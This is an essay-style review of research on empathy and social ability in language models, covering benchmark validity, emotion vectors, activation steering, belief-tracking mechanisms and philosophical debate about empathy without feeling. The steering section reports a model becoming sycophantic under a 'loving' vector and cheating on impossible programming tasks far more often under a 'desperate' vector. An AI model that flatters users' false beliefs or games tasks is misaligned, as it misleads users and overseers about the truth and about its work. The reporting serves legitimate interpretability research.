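Pairs like these are common even when two abilities are closely related. If social skill and problem-solving correlated .70, as in *HEART*, models with the same problem-solving score would still differ in social skill. Their standard deviation would be 71% of the standard deviation among all models (the square root of 1 − .70²), and two of them picked at random would differ by about 0.8 of that full standard deviation on average. Fifteen models are also too few to show that the two abilities are independent. Even if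 the measured correlation were zero, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from −.5 to .5.

SocialArena also has a problem with convergent validity. The ranking of the models changes with the kind of scene, but it should stay roughly the same if all the scenes measured one social ability. The rankings for workplace, neighbour and business scenes resemble the ranking for conflict scenes, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to the many conflicts those scenes contain. The benchmark may be measuring several skills, in which case there is no single social ability that could be separate from problem-solving.

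A convincing study would give several dozen models at least two social tests with different formats and scorers, along with tests of mathematics and coding, and then have users talk to the models. It would also need to choose the models carefully. Kearns notes that companies may release only models that did well in internal tests, which can distort correlations, and successive versions of one model are not independent cases.

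### Reading a model's internal activity

Correlations between scores are weak evidence of how a model arrives at its answers, because two systems can give matching answers through different computations. Researchers with access to a model can examine the computation itself. The model converts each word or part of a word in its input into a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer before predicting what comes next. These numbers are the model's internal activity.

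Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. They had it write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each one they calculated an "emotion vector":

vector = average activity in stories about the emotion − average activity across all the emotions

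They could then measure how far the internal activity produced by any new text pointed in that direction. Recovering information from internal activity in this way is called decoding. One message came from someone who had forgotten their mother's birthday, and whose mother had found out they were at a party instead. It activated the vector for "guilty".

In one message, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The model also represented the current speaker's emotions along one set of directions and the other party's along a second, nearly unrelated set. It used the same two sets whether the speakers were a person and an assistant or two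 characters in a story. Empathy requires something like this separation, because an assistant replying to a grieving user should not confuse the user's grief with its own calm.

Decoding can nevertheless succeed for uninteresting reasons. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the emotion analysis without a language model. He used static word vectors, which record only which other words each word tends to appear near, and averaged them for each story. Averaging discards word order, so "the nurse blamed the daughter" and "the daughter blamed the nurse" have the same representation. When he compared a story about a given emotion with a story about a different one, this method ranked the matching story higher 84–88% of the time. With 12 emotions to choose from, it identified the correct one for 41–51% of the stories, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

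A story about grief evidently shares vocabulary with other stories about grief, even if the word "grief" never appears. Anthropic had not released the original stories, so Barenholtz used ones that another model had written to similar instructions, and the comparison is therefore not exact. He accepts that averaged words cannot explain results like the Tylenol dose one, where the wording hardly changes.

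Sofroniew and colleagues trained a decoder to detect emotions that a character felt but did not show. On new examples of the same kind, it identified the right one of 15 emotions 76% of the time. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers concluded that the decoder had probably learned quirks of its training data, and they found no good evidence that the model keeps a constant record of each character's mood.

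An accurate decoder shows only that the information is present in the model, but not whether the model uses it. To find that out, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

### Changing the activity

Sofroniew and colleagues steered a model by adding or subtracting emotion vectors, much as Kirk and colleagues had steered friendliness. Adding "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to check. With "loving" added, it called the paintings "a profound gift" and asked what the user would love to paint next. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained for warmth, and the steering result suggests one way that training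 could produce it.

Adding "desperate" also made the model much more likely to cheat on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The cheating rate rose from about 5% at the lowest setting to about 70% at the highest. In some of these runs the text showed no visible sign of desperation, so the representation does more than store emotional phrases.

It is less clear what this implies about understanding other people. The vectors in these experiments mostly correspond to the emotions of the current speaker, which here was the assistant. A more direct test of empathy would leave the user's message alone, change only the model's representation of the user's emotion from, say, guilt to anger, and check whether the reply changed appropriately. Steering is also crude, because a strong push can put a model into a state it would never reach by reading. *Extracting and Steering Emotion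 Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that emotion vectors changed behaviour in every model tested, the smallest of which had only 124 million parameters. Nobody would expect a model that small to comfort anyone well, so emotion representations that affect behaviour cannot be enough for social skill.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used a more precise intervention to study beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. Neither knows what the other has done. Asked what Carla believes her own container holds, Llama 3 70B correctly answers "coffee".

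The researchers also ran the model on a second story, which reversed the order of the characters and changed the drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the model's activity at the end of the question from the second story's run into the first's. When they copied a late layer, the model answered "tea", as if the copied activity contained the answer itself. When they copied a middle layer, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

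That odd answer is the most informative part of the experiment. It makes sense if the middle layers hold a pointer, something like "the first drink mentioned", which the model looks up a few layers later. In the first story, the first drink is beer. Simply matching stories to remembered answers would not explain the answer "beer". The researchers had predicted the result from their account of the mechanism, which they call a "lookback".

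They found a similar mechanism for what characters can see. They copied the model's activity for a sentence stating that one character could observe the other into a story where that character could not. The model's answer then changed from "unknown" to the drink the character would have seen.

This is strong evidence that the model keeps track of who believes what and uses that record to answer. But the evidence is narrow, because each experiment used 80 simple stories that the model already answered correctly, so the results do not explain its failures. The containers were opaque, and a sentence stated who could see whom. Stories about transparent containers have no such sentence, which may partly explain why newer models still fail them. The lookback also seems to be a general way of retrieving information from earlier in a text. A model might use it to remember which box is in which room,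 with no minds involved, so the problem of discriminant validity arises inside the model as well. One could reply that people also use general-purpose memory to keep track of beliefs.

Freiesleben considers whether such findings could establish that a model has an ability, rather than only behaving as if it did. He thinks they are still too fragmentary, because most concern narrow things such as a place or an arithmetic operation. The work on beliefs and emotions comes closer to the abilities that matter here, but it is far from identifying a mechanism for noticing, unprompted, that a bereaved woman blames herself for taking a phone call.

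### Arguments that empathy needs more than understanding

None of this shows that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues describe "functional emotions", patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion, and say that these do not imply subjective experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise says the strongest evidence concerns "emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions". Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a chatbot that understood the woman perfectly but felt nothing would lack something essential to empathy.

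One argument is that empathy requires feeling. This is true by some definitions, including de Vignemont and Singer's, but a definition cannot establish that the missing feeling matters. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather made a more substantial case in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2022), arguing that emotional empathy contributes to patient care in ways that purely cognitive empathy cannot. A doctor who is moved by a patient's fear may pay attention to different things, and the patient may confide more in a doctor who seems moved.

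Some evidence counts against parts of this argument. The chatbot users whom Cao and colleagues interviewed shared sensitive information even though most thought AI could not care about them. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, how much empathy people said they felt barely predicted how well they expressed it. Neither study involved doctors with real patients, where more depends on noticing the right thing. The functional emotions also complicate the argument, because if an internal state can direct a system's attention and alter its decisions whether or not the system feels anything, feeling may not be the only thing that can do so.

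In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), Anat Perry of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem made a second argument, that human empathy means something because people have limited time and emotional energy and choose to spend some of it on us. The Association for Psychological Science adds that a chatbot's concern is effortless "because it is not concerned at all".

Effort could matter because it is evidence of caring. Suppose that 90% of the acquaintances who care about the bereaved woman would write to her, and 30% of those who don't would write out of politeness. Someone who cares is then three times as likely to write, so a message is evidence that the sender cares. A chatbot offers condolences to everyone who reports a death, so she cannot tell from its condolences whether it cares. But this makes effort a sign of caring rather than a part of it, since a nurse to whom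 kindness comes easily is no less empathetic than one who has to struggle.

The argument from choice has a similar gap. Emotional contagion is involuntary, yet most psychologists count it as a kind of empathy. Choice seems more important for compassion, because the woman may value the fact that her friend could have stayed at home.

The third argument is about relationships. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Molly Crockett of Princeton University distinguishes between "thin" and "thick" empathy. Roughly, thin empathy is what a reader can find in the words of a reply, while thick empathy also includes the shared history and commitment behind them. Desmond Ong says the purpose of thick empathy is to build a relationship, so that a person who needs help in future knows whom to turn to. For example, a friend who comforts the woman tonight may also drive her to the funeral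 next week.

If Crockett is right, blind comparisons of written replies leave out most of what people have to offer. They usually compare a model with a stranger who can send only one message and will never meet the recipient. A model that does better than the stranger may still be unable to replace a friend. But many people who turn to a chatbot at two in the morning have no friend available, and for them the stranger may be the fairer comparison.

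### The value of empathy without feeling

Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom replied to such arguments in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024). They argued that AI's expressions of empathy can improve people's lives, without claiming that AI feels anything, and that human empathy has serious faults. People find empathy tiring, avoid it when they can, and give more of it to those who resemble them. A chatbot does not get tired, and it could in principle respond as well to an unpopular stranger as to a friend.

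The dispute is less polarized than the titles suggest. Perry and Inzlicht worked together on the review *AI-Generated Empathy*. Some uses of AI also satisfy both sides. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which volunteers on a mental health platform received AI suggestions for improving their messages. Readers often rated the joint replies as more empathic than those that people had written alone. The volunteers still chose to help and may have felt a good deal of empathy, while the software improved the wording. However, Rubin and colleagues found that recipients who suspect such help tend to value a message less.

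Much of the disagreement rests on premises that researchers could test.

| Premise | Empirical? | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy includes feeling by definition | No | Only an argument for using the word that way |
| Feeling helps a carer notice what matters | Yes | Whether carers who are more moved detect more of what patients leave unsaid |
| People confide more in someone they think feels for them | Yes | How much people disclose when told truthfully who is listening |
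| People value a reply more if it took effort | Yes | The same reply with different accounts of how long it took to write |
| Concern counts only if one could have withheld it | No | Cases such as involuntary kindness |
| AI shares fewer human biases about who deserves empathy | Yes | The same trouble from users of different backgrounds |
| Expressed empathy without feeling leaves people better off | Yes | Trials that follow recipients for months |

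The case for empathic AI depends mostly on the last premise, which the evidence so far supports better for the hour after a conversation than for the following month.

In *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (2024), Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues argued that it does matter to the person receiving the empathy. They began with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experience they want while they believe it is real. Nozick expected most people to refuse a life in the machine because they want to do things and have friends, not just feel as if they do. Someone who feels cared for by a system that does not care may be in a similar position.

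Part of this is an empirical claim about what happens when people find out they were talking to software. The woman who thought she was texting a helpline volunteer may feel cheated when she learns the truth, and the comfort may not last. The AI penalty is evidence that knowing matters, though most experiments measure it within minutes and with less serious problems. The claim applies less well to people who already know what they are using. Someone who says that a chatbot understands them but cannot care has no false belief to lose, unlike a person in Nozick's machine.

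The other part does not depend on anyone finding out. Even if the woman never learned the truth and felt better for the rest of her life, one could still think she had missed something, because she wanted a person to care and nobody did. A survey could measure how many people agree, but not whether they are right.
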